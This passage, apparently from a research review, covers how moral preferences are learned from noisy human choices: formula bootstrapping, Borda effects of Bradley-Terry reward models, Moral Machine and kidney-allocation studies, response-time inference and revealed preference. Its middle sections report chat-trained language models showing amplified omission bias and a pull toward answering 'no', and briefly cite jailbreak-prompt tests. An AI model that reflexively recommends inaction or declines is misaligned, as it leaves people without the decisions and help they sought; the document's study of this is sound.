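judge's accuracy = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub> + C × √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) × √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

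formula's accuracy = G × R<sub>e</sub>

Here R<sub>e</sub> measures how well a weighted sum can predict the true diagnosis, and R<sub>s</sub> measures how well a weighted sum can predict the judge's diagnosis. G is the correlation between the predictions of those two sums, and C is the correlation between the parts of the true diagnosis and the judge's diagnosis that the sums leave unexplained. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R<sub>e</sub> was 0.46, R<sub>s</sub> was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The judge's accuracy is 0.24 from the first term plus 0.05 from the second. Replacing the judge with the formula adds 0.07 by removing inconsistency but loses the 0.05 that came from the judge's insight.

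Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. Fitting a formula to that average lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the random error. Goldberg also quotes a 1965 warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a formula fitted to their decisions will weight that information wrongly too.

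Later work broadly confirmed the finding. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, cites three studies in which such formulas improved companies' production decisions. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found only one published exception, a study of loan officers predicting bankruptcies, and a reanalysis that rescaled the financial data reversed its result.

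Dawes's review also gives evidence against the idea that the formulas do well because they capture a judge's skill in weighting the factors. Dawes and a colleague tried random weights, keeping only the direction of each factor, so that better test scores always counted in a student's favour. Across five comparisons, random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better. In one comparison, students predicted other students' first-year grades with an average correlation of 0.33, while formulas fitted to their judgments reached 0.50, random weights 0.51 and equal weights 0.60. Much of the benefit came from knowing which factors mattered and applying any sensible weights consistently. Freedman and colleagues found something similar when evenly spaced patient weights produced nearly the same kidney matches as the public's weights.

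All of these studies had an outcome to check against, such as a diagnosis or a grade. Kidney allocation has records of how long patients survived, but not of which patient should have received the kidney. A formula fitted to a person's moral choices can be more consistent than that person, but nobody can measure its moral accuracy the way Goldberg measured diagnostic accuracy.

The part that a formula leaves out may also matter more in ethics. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, proved that for some reasonable preferences, any weighted sum has an error comparable to that of guessing. Preferences with thresholds can cause this kind of problem. For example, someone may care about extra years of life only once a patient is likely to survive the operation. Fitting a weighted sum would remove part of that rule as if it were noise. Kitch and Shah instead assume only that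 improving one criterion never lowers the overall judgment. Their method stays close to a weighted sum only when the data support one.

The researchers applied the method to peer review at a machine-learning conference, where reviewers score a paper on several criteria and also give an overall rating. They fitted one function to all the reviewers and measured how far each rating departed from what the function implied, calling these departures a bias. In a simplified model of the decision process, removing them would change nearly 16 percent of decisions. But a reviewer who consistently cares more about originality than the average reviewer has made no mistake, and fitting one function to everyone treats that difference of opinion as an error.

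### Pooling people with different values

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their *Borda count* when people's answers depend on information missing from the model's input. This missing information, which they call *hidden context*, may be who is answering, which instructions they had, or what mood they were in. Borda count is a voting rule that gives each option points for its place on every ballot. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place none.

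Suppose patient A has waited 7 years and has no dependents, B has waited 3 years and has two, and C has waited 2 years and has one. The people ranking them are neither confused nor inconsistent, but they value different things. Sixty percent care only about waiting time and rank the patients A, B, C, while the other 40 percent care only about dependents and rank them B, C, A.

| Patient | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average points |
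|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

B wins, although 60 percent of people prefer A to B. Without C on the list, A would win by 60 to 40. The group's choice between A and B therefore depends on whether the list includes C, a patient whom nobody ranks first. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The result follows from how a Bradley-Terry model fits its data. At the best fit, each patient's predicted win rates must add up to the same total as their actual win rates. A beats B 60 percent of the time and C 60 percent of the time, for a total of 1.2. B beats A 40 percent of the time and C every time, for a total of 1.4. A patient's predicted win rates rise with their score, so B must have a higher score than A. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. With these scores, the model predicts that 58 percent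 of people would choose B over A, when only 40 percent actually do.

The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each option any score. Real datasets meet these conditions only roughly. If a survey rarely included C, for instance, C would have little influence and A would come out ahead. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites another caution, from Dai and Fleisig, that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of replies and changes as developers collect more data.

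B is first or second for everyone, while A is last for 40 percent, so a committee looking for a compromise might well choose B, as Borda does. But A beats each rival head to head, and many people think such an option should always win. A designer who fits a Bradley-Terry model takes a side in this dispute, perhaps without knowing it exists.

Another way to combine people's views is to average how much each outcome matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose the information benefits each of the 20 percent who are poor by 10 units and annoys each of the others by 1 unit. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But 80 percent of comparisons favor not mentioning the grant, so the model learns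 to leave it out.

More data wouldn't solve this, because a comparison records which option a person prefers but not how strongly. The researchers proved that, with hidden context, no method using comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average benefit. Some methods can in special cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, but that describes noise better than it describes people with opposing values. A Borda count gives less influence to extreme preferences than an average does. This hurts the poorer students but would also limit a small group of fanatics, so a Borda count isn't always worse.

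Borda counts also reward dishonesty. In the kidney example, the 60 percent could get A chosen by falsely ranking the patients A, C, B. A would still average 1.2 points, but B would fall to 0.8 and C would rise to 1.0. People who understood the system could answer this way, and their false answers would look like sincere preferences in the data.

### Letting models of individuals vote

Noothigattu and colleagues tried to make the voting explicit in a system for self-driving cars. A summary model averages everyone's weights, and in principle a voting rule then chooses among the outcomes the car faces. They proved that, for the kind of summary model they used, the outcome with the highest average score is an acceptable winner under Borda and most other common voting rules. Removing a losing outcome from the list doesn't change the choice, so this method avoids the reversal in the kidney example.

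The researchers compared the summary with a Borda vote among rankings drawn from the individual models. The two methods gave the same winner in 98.2 percent of cases with two outcomes and 95.1 percent with ten. This shows that summarising loses little compared with letting the individual models vote, but not that those models represent people well. Visitors to the Moral Machine made about 14 comparisons each, while each model used 23 features. In the researchers' simulations, which used 10 features, learned models picked the right winner 84 percent of the time after 30 comparisons per person and 92 percent after 100. The researchers acknowledged that hurried or poorly informed visitors may have answered inconsistently, but believed that much of this noise would cancel out. That is reasonable for independent slips, but averaging would not remove biases that visitors share.

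Averaging weights also gives more influence to people who answer more consistently. In a model of this type, their weights are larger than those of people who have the same priorities but waver.

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied averaging in a simplified population of two groups, each with identical members. They found that when the groups disagree, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and that the gap widens as the groups' priorities diverge. The weights that express each group's priorities can be drawn as an arrow. The paper's formulas imply that a minority of 20 percent wins about 16 percent of disputes if the arrows are at right angles, and about 6 percent if they are 150 degrees apart, so that the groups nearly oppose each other. If the groups report their weights strategically, there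 may be no stable outcome, and in any stable outcome without randomised strategies, the majority wins every dispute.

Feffer and colleagues discuss the alternative of picking a person at random and following that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences, and a minority of 20 percent wins 20 percent of disputes on average. An imitator at temperature 1 effectively does this for each decision, since drawing from the average of everyone's answers is the same as picking a person at random and drawing one of that person's answers. It therefore preserves the minority's influence but also reproduces everyone's slips, including those that a lower temperature would remove.

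### Showing disagreement instead of averaging it

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a *distributional* reward model, which gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one. Two patients could both average 5, one because everyone scores them near 5 and the other because half of people would score them 9 and half 1. An ordinary reward model would give both patients the same score, but a distributional model can give the second a wider spread, which shows the disagreement even if no one recorded which group each answer came from.

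The researchers tested the method on chatbot data in which some people had chosen the more helpful of two replies and others the more harmless. A standard reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25 percent of jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One version of the distributional model did so for 32 percent, but the rate fell to 13 percent when the researchers judged each reply by the low end of its range of possible scores. The model still picked the more helpful reply to ordinary requests 66 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the standard model.

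Judging by the bottom of the range makes sense for a chatbot, because a reply that some raters consider dangerous is often worth avoiding. In kidney allocation, the same rule would favour patients to whom few people strongly object. That could disadvantage anyone with an unpopular medical history, so using the rule there needs its own moral defence. A wide range may also arise because people hold opposing values or because they answer at random.

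*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a more recent model for deciding who should receive humanitarian aid first, designed partly to avoid Borda-style averaging. The model contains eight scoring formulas, each a readable list of weights. A second component sets how much each formula counts for each participant, based on information such as their language, country and response times. If some participants put need first and others put fairness between regions first, the model can keep the two views in separate formulas.

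Nowak has so far trained AllotNet only on about 104 million simulated responses. They came from a synthetic population with hidden moral types whose priorities Nowak set in advance, because real moral data has no known correct answers to check the model against. The model recovered the order of importance of the criteria exactly, but it recovered the hidden types less well, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results show that the method can find distinct moral types in a very large dataset if they exist, but not that real people fall into such types or that the model could find them in the far smaller study Nowak plans.

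Keeping the groups separate also postpones the question of how much each should count. AllotNet's planner still needs one set of weights to rank households, and Nowak has a human choose those weights and review the resulting queue.

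## Which ethically doubtful choices do models copy or enlarge?

People can choose consistently and still choose badly. If everyone always gave the only kidney to a man over a woman, their answers would never change on a retest. A model trained on those answers would copy the preference, and no consistency test would reveal the problem.

Models can learn doubtful preferences from human choices, but later training can also add or strengthen them. A badly designed test can make a model appear to have a preference it lacks.

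### Age, sex and status in the Moral Machine

Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Takemoto notes in *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) that they also mildly favoured women over men. They favoured athletes over obese people, and characters classed as higher in social status, such as executives and pregnant women, over those classed as lower, such as criminals.

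Few ethicists object to saving more lives, but many reject sex and status as grounds for choosing whom to save. Neither sex nor status gives anyone a stronger claim to rescue, and a car that spared executives would shift the risk of an accident onto people who are already worse off. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government ruled out any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition in unavoidable accidents. Age is the most disputed of these, because someone who dies young loses more years of life, so a person can favour the young without thinking that old people matter less.

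The argument for using public judgments anyway is that the decision will depend on somebody's judgment either way. Freedman and colleagues point out that in a kidney exchange, the moral decision is hard to separate from a matching problem too large for people to solve by hand. Software that ignores the public still has to choose between equally large matchings, using a rule that its designers picked. The designers are a small, unelected group, and patients may never learn the rule.

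This is a good argument against leaving the choice to programmers, but it doesn't require copying every public preference. A legislature or a hospital committee can exclude a feature, publish its reasons, and use public judgments to weight the rest. Asking the public which features should count may not remove the disputed ones, since age was among the most frequent answers when Freedman and colleagues asked. Excluding a feature can also fail if other features reveal it, as the hours a patient could work after a transplant partly reveal the patient's age.

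### When the test creates the preference

Takemoto put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to four language models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and a small version of Llama 2. Most shared people's preferences for saving humans and larger groups. All except Llama 2 favoured women and pedestrians more strongly than people did, and GPT-4 also had a stronger preference than people did for sparing those who obeyed the law. The models appeared to have copied human preferences and enlarged several of them.

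Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a flaw in this test. Each question offered "Case 1" and "Case 2", but Takemoto's program divided the characters unevenly between the two labels. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have appeared to favour men over women, the old over the young, and high status over low about three times in four.

The labels also affected the models' choices. When the researchers replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios and put them to four open models in 16 formats, which differed in labels, order, punctuation and minor wording. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 13 percent of scenarios,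 and the other three did so for at most 1.3 percent.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. That goes further than their data, because Llama 3.1 was much steadier on some features than on others. In one test, the model chose which of two groups to save when the groups differed in only one respect, and the researchers checked whether it gave the same answer to three versions of the question. Answers chosen by coin toss would not all match 75 percent of the time. Llama 3.1's answers did not all match 16 percent of the time for humans against pets, 22 percent for larger against smaller groups, 45 percent for high against low status, and 70 percent for women against men. It had a fairly stable preference for saving humans and larger groups, and hardly any detectable preference between the sexes.

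### Doing nothing and saying "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) studies two biases that are easy to confuse. They are *omission bias*, a preference for inaction whatever the outcome, and *yes-no bias*, a preference for answering either "yes" or "no" whatever the question.

| Kidney is on its way to | Question | Who gets it if the answer is "no" |
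|---|---|---|
| Patient A | Should I redirect it to B? | A |
| Patient A | Should I let it go to A? | B |
| Patient B | Should I redirect it to A? | B |
| Patient B | Should I let it go to B? | A |

A model that consistently chooses A to receive the kidney answers no, yes, yes, no. One with a pure omission bias answers no, yes, no, yes, so it never redirects the kidney. One with a pure bias toward "no" answers no all four times, so the wording of the question determines who gets the kidney.

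The first of the paper's four studies compared language models with 285 people from a representative US sample. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2023 and 2024. People and models faced 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The second study, with 474 people, reworded dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The third, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

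In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people. This held whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so respect for rules doesn't explain it. The models were also more altruistic than people in the self-interest problems, but this depended on whether altruism required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

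The yes-no bias was smaller but harder to defend. In the Reddit dilemmas, rewording the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Most models leaned toward "no". An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception.

Omission bias is common in people, so the models may have copied it and made it stronger. People's moral choices show little tendency to favor answering "no", so the models are very unlikely to have copied their strong tendency to do so from those choices.

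### Did chat training cause it?

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The first had learned only to predict text. The second had further training as a chatbot, and the third, called Centaur, had further training on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases.

This is fairly good evidence that the biases don't come straight from human text or from imitating people's choices, since the versions trained on those showed neither bias. Averaging is also an unlikely cause, since the text-only version had no strong bias to enlarge. Still, the comparison covers only one family of models, and a text-only model that answered almost at random would also look unbiased.

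Developers also train chat models on people's ratings of replies. Perhaps raters reward cautious advice even when they would act if the decision were theirs. The model would then still have learned from human judgments, but from judgments about how a chatbot should talk. Cheung and colleagues did not test this. They warn that the intuitions of both laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI", which is a problem whether developers rely on laypeople's judgments or their own.

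### Newer models

A model might favor "yes" because of the word itself, because it usually comes first on the page, or because it affirms whatever the question proposed. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities by asking whether a model approved or opposed, swapping the printed order, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The study covered ten models from 2025 and 2026, twenty dilemmas and 1.35 million trials.

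All ten models showed some bias of this kind, but the causes differed. With extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when endorsing it meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". Huang attributes 70 of those points to the word and 21 to its position, and found almost no reluctance to affirm once the labels were neutral. (Huang could decode only part of this model's output, so the exact figures are uncertain.) GPT-5.6-Luna had a gap of only 8 points in the ordinary test, so a designer who only swapped "approve" for "oppose" would have judged it nearly unbiased. With neutral labels, however, it clearly favored the affirmative answer, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

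These biases were largest on dilemmas where a model rated the two courses of action similarly, much as people waver most on close calls. Extended reasoning removed most of Sonnet 4.5's gap but did not help every model equally. Changing the answer format worked better. When models stated a decision in their own words and a second model classified it, the results agreed well with separate numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). Much of these models' yes-no bias therefore comes from the question format and need not affect advice given in ordinary prose.

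### Measuring inaction without calling it wrong

A model that recommends inaction may have good reasons, so Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, count a model as biased only if it recommends inaction in two versions of a case where inaction has opposite results. In one case, a driver has hit a deer, and it is suffering. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" to both "Will you have your friend do it?" and "Will you stop your friend?" lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second.

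The benchmark has 218 such pairs. To find hard cases, the researchers gave a language model five roles, including a utilitarian, a Kantian and a care ethicist, and kept the pairs in which at least two roles consistently led it to choose opposite outcomes. They then tested thirteen other models without roles.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% |
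| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% |

Larger models did better than smaller ones in the three families that allowed a comparison. A low rate of omission bias isn't enough, because a model can also reverse the outcome by recommending intervention in both versions, as Gemini 2.0 Flash often did. The rates come from unusually difficult cases. The eight models in the main test averaged 30 percent on the chosen pairs but 17 percent on a random sample from the full pool. Lee and colleagues tested no people, so the benchmark can't show whether any model is more biased than the humans it learned from.

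In OMIT, "no" always means inaction, which is like asking only the first and third questions in the kidney table. A model that answered "no" to everything would score 100 percent for omission bias. Sonnet 4.5 scored only 18 percent despite the pull toward "no" that Huang measured, so that pull evidently varies with the questions. How much it contributed to the other scores is unknown.

The definition also makes the moral assumption that a sound judgment should favor the same outcome in both versions, though it doesn't treat inaction as wrong. A doctor who thinks it wrong to take back a kidney already promised to a patient will refuse to redirect it, whichever patient has the promise. OMIT would record this as a bias, even though the doctor is following a constraint.

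Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the bias with different prompts. Asking Gemma 3 12B to reason step by step before answering cut its rate from 55 to 10 percent. Part of that drop only replaced one inconsistency with another, since the share of pairs in which the model chose action in both versions rose from 1 to 23 percent, but the share with a consistent preference also rose, from 44 to 67 percent. Asking the same model for a tentative answer and then for the best case against it raised the rate of bias to 81 percent. The researchers suggest that once a model has answered in favour of inaction, its later reasoning tends to justify that answer.

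### Who gets the kidney?

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 kidney allocation questions that people had answered in earlier studies. One set had 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. The models mostly agreed with the majority of people when patients differed only in age or only in drinking, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They often disagreed with the majority about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to prefer patients with fewer.

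The differences between people and models grew when patients' features conflicted. Using the eight profiles from Freedman and colleagues' study, the researchers found that people generally put age before drinking but would pass over a young patient who both drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Four models instead applied a strict order of priority, without exceptions. DeepSeek's two models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

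On the hard questions from Boerstler and colleagues' study, most models often chose the patient whom most people had turned down. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and to working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. Disagreeing with the majority isn't necessarily a fault. Many doctors would defend counting the years a transplant adds, and a designer might want a model to drop some human preferences, such as the one against obese patients.

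Some of these priorities depended on how the questions were presented. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked drinking above age when earlier questions remained in the conversation, but did the reverse when each question was asked separately. Describing Patient B before Patient A changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient in 36 percent of the 14 pairs, but changed none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences. These changes occurred only in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependents, so the models' preferences on age alone and on drinking alone seem more stable.

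The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across the 14 pairs, people gave the less popular answer 17 percent of the time, and the models between 0.2 and 6 percent. The comparison is between many people and repeated answers from one model, so the human figure combines disagreement between people with each person's own inconsistency. Dickerson and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that a hospital would query a single model repeatedly. That is a fair point about the effect on patients, since the minority's view would almost never decide a case.

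When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most questions, but the models seldom did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often of the models, but still much less often than people. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may choose the coin because they don't want to accept agency. Others may believe that a lottery is the only fair way to decide, and a model that always names a patient goes against the wishes of both groups.

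### What training on human choices changed

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller open models, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, on kidney decisions by 132 people. The models learned from 30 answers per person and predicted the other 10. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58 to 77 percent accuracy when people had to pick a patient, and from 45 to 66 percent when they could also flip a coin. A simple decision tree trained on the same answers reached 78 and 64 percent, so the language model's general knowledge gave it little advantage.

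None of the four models had ever chosen to flip a coin before this training. Afterwards they chose it often, but more than 60 percent of their flips fell on questions where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75 percent of the flips that people did make. This may be partly unavoidable, because the models saw the two patients' profiles but nothing about the person answering, so they could not tell someone who always prefers a lottery from someone who never does.

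Fine-tuning also gives the clearest case of copying. The models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did before fine-tuning, and about as often as people did afterwards. People disagree about whether a patient's past drinking should count at all, and the training that made the models more accurate also taught them the majority's side.

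## When can consistent preferences be recovered from inconsistent choices?

Contradictory answers can still reveal a consistent ranking if the person has one, picks the option they rank higher more than half the time in every comparison, and makes mistakes that are independent of each other. Choices alone seldom show whether these conditions hold. The standard economic test of consistency doesn't show this reliably either, because people who follow a clear principle can fail it and people who choose at random can pass.

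### Repeating the question

Suppose a person has a settled ranking of eight patients but sometimes picks the lower-ranked patient in a pair. Asking about every pair many times recovers the ranking under three assumptions. The ranking stays the same throughout, the person picks the higher-ranked patient more than half the time in every pair, and one mistake doesn't change the chance of another. With enough answers, the share favouring the higher-ranked patient in each pair settles near its long-run rate, which is above half. The majority answer is then correct for all 28 pairs, and together these answers give the ranking.

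The number of repetitions depends on how close the person comes to guessing. If the person picks the better patient with probability p, the chance that this patient fails to win a majority of n answers is at most

e^(−2n(p − 0.5)²)

Thirty-six answers per pair are enough for a 95 percent chance of getting all 28 pairs right if p is at least 0.8 in every pair. That number rises to 317 if p can be as low as 0.6, and to 31,640 if it can be as low as 0.51. Nobody will answer one question that many times, so in practice the closest pairs stay unresolved.

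Asking the same question repeatedly reveals much less about a person's preferences when their answers aren't independent or their preferences change. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it to stay consistent gives the researcher only one piece of information, however many times they are asked. If someone changes their mind partway through, their majority answer reflects whichever view they held longer.

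A person whose priorities shift from day to day may have no overall ranking to recover. Suppose someone ranks three patients A, B, C on days when they put waiting time first, B, C, A when they put dependents first, and C, A, B when they put years of life gained first. If the three kinds of day are equally common, the person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Collecting more answers would only confirm this cycle. Benavoli and Azzimonti therefore use one kind of model for people with several conflicting utilities and others for people who make random errors or can't tell close options apart.

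### Does the more frequent choice show the preference?

Economists often describe inconsistent choices with a *random utility model*, in which each option has a fixed underlying value plus a disturbance that changes from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the option with the highest total. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) points out that choosing A more than half the time doesn't prove that A has the higher underlying value without an assumption about the disturbances.

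For example, on three days out of four a person favours Patient A by 1 unit because A has waited longer. On the fourth day the person thinks about B's dependents and favours B by 5 units. The person chooses A 75 percent of the time, but A's average advantage is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5, so B has the higher underlying value. Observing a hundred choices would still show A chosen more often. Within one person, as among the rich and poor students in the college grant example, the majority can favour one option while the average strength of preference favours the other.

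If the disturbances are symmetric, favouring each option equally often and by similar amounts, the majority choice reveals the preference. Bradley-Terry models make this assumption. Choices alone cannot confirm it, because nobody observes the disturbances.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose using response times instead. People usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. In the example above, the person would choose B quickly, because those choices come from strong feelings. The researchers proved that a person who chooses A with probability p > 0.5 values A at least as highly as B if

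F<sub>B</sub>(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F<sub>A</sub>(t) for every time t,

where F<sub>A</sub>(t) is the share of A choices that the person made within t seconds, and F<sub>B</sub>(t) is the same for B. With p = 0.75, the share of B choices made within any time limit must be no more than three times the share of A choices made within it. Quick choices of B would break the condition, and the researcher could then draw no conclusion.

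The kidney data are somewhat reassuring. On the hard pair that Boerstler and colleagues timed, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer, as we would expect if they preferred the usual answer. The average times don't prove that they did, because the condition has to hold at every time limit. The method also assumes that a larger difference in value always produces a faster answer. That assumption may be less safe for moral questions, where people can take longer to decide because they feel strongly.

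When disturbances are symmetric, response times can reveal preferences between options that the person never compared. If a person chooses C over A slowly and C over B quickly, A must be closer than B to C in value, so the person prefers A to B. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that this inference requires a particular percentile of the response times for each pair, not the average.

### Learning from pairs that never repeat

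Most moral datasets contain many different questions and few repeats. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, proved that a researcher can still recover a person's utility function from such data, in the limit, when choices are noisy. Their options are lists of numbers, such as the tonnes of relief supplies that a donor sends to a northern and a southern region. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

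- Sending more to both regions is always better.
- Preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, so a tiny change in an option never reverses a clear preference.
- Preferences are *locally strict*, which rules out broad regions in which the person is indifferent among all the options.
- The researcher draws the options at random and independently, and every part of the range has a chance of appearing.
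- In every pair, the person picks the better option with a probability that exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin. The error rate may otherwise vary from pair to pair.
- The utility function is limited in one of two ways. Either its value cannot change faster than some fixed rate, or doubling (or otherwise rescaling) both options never changes which is better.

The method is to find the allowed utility function that agrees with the most recorded choices. It works because a person's noisy choices agree with their own ranking more often, on average, than with any other ranking. Because of continuity, a choice from one pair of options is evidence about similar pairs, so asking about similar pairs can replace repeating the same question.

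As the number of choices grows, the estimated utility function converges to the true one, on a scale that the researchers fix in advance. On this scale, an allocation's score is the amount each recipient would get in an equal split that the person finds just as good. For example, if a donor finds sending 4 tonnes north and 2 south as good as sending 2.8 tonnes to each, the score is 2.8.

Fixing the scale matters because estimated scores can be wrong even when the estimated ranking is correct. Suppose the true scores of two allocations differ by 1, and successive estimates put the difference at 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on. Every estimate ranks the allocations correctly, but the estimated difference approaches zero, so in the limit the donor appears indifferent between them.

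Convergence may also be very slow. For preferences that survive rescaling, the paper's bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4d)), where n is the number of choices and d is the number of features. Halving the bound takes 256 times as much data with two features, and about a million times as much with five, as in a short patient profile. This is a worst-case bound, and a method may do far better on real data, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee useful accuracy from sixty answers. The bound also requires a class of utility functions too limited to fit every possible pattern of answers to an unlimited number of questions.

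The fixed margin is the hardest assumption to accept. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance of a correct choice approaches one half as options become more similar, and people do waver most when options are close. If options can be arbitrarily similar, the theorem therefore doesn't cover a person who follows the formula exactly. A Bradley-Terry model can recover such a person's scores, but only by assuming the precise form of the errors, which Chambers and colleagues wanted to avoid.

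The theorem also doesn't cover two kinds of participants from earlier sections. The simulated participants who always put the longest wait first, and used dependents only to break ties, violate continuity, since one extra day of waiting can outweigh any number of dependents. The participant who thinks every patient has an equal claim violates local strictness. An earlier paper, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019), used local strictness to prove that any preferences that fit all of a person's choices must converge to the true ones. Without local strictness, a researcher will find a best-fitting ranking even for choices made by tossing a coin.

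### Dividing relief between two regions

Economists have long studied a different kind of data, in which a person divides a budget at several sets of prices. Suppose a donor has 10 units of money on each of two occasions, and the cost of delivering a tonne of supplies changes between them.

| Cost per tonne (north, south) | Tonnes the donor sends (north, south) | Cost of that choice | Cost of the other occasion's choice |
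|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 4, 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 10 | 8 |

On the first occasion, the donor could have sent 2 tonnes north and 4 south at a cost of 8, leaving 2 for extra supplies. If more relief is always better, the donor must strictly prefer (4, 2) to (2, 4). The same reasoning implies the reverse preference on the second occasion.

The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP, forbids such contradictions. Choosing a bundle *directly reveals* a preference for it over every other bundle that cost no more at the time. These preferences can form a chain, as when X is preferred to Y and Y to Z. GARP requires that if a person's choices reveal a preference for X over Z, directly or through a chain, then X did not cost strictly less than Z when the person chose Z. The donor violates GARP because the donor's choices reveal a preference for (4, 2) over (2, 4), yet (4, 2) was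 cheaper when the donor chose (2, 4).

*Afriat's theorem*, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, links this test to utility. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets it out, three statements about a finite set of budget choices are equivalent:

1. The choices satisfy GARP.
2. For each occasion t there is a utility number u<sub>t</sub> and a positive number λ<sub>t</sub> such that, for every pair of occasions, u<sub>s</sub> − u<sub>t</sub> ≤ λ<sub>t</sub> × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at those prices).
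3. Some continuous utility function, in which more is better and extra amounts never add increasing value, makes every choice the best that the person could afford.

The second statement turns the search for a utility function into a set of inequalities that a computer can check. For the donor, the inequalities are u<sub>2</sub> − u<sub>1</sub> ≤ −2λ<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>1</sub> − u<sub>2</sub> ≤ −2λ<sub>2</sub>. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>), which is impossible because both λs are positive, so no utility function of this kind fits both choices.

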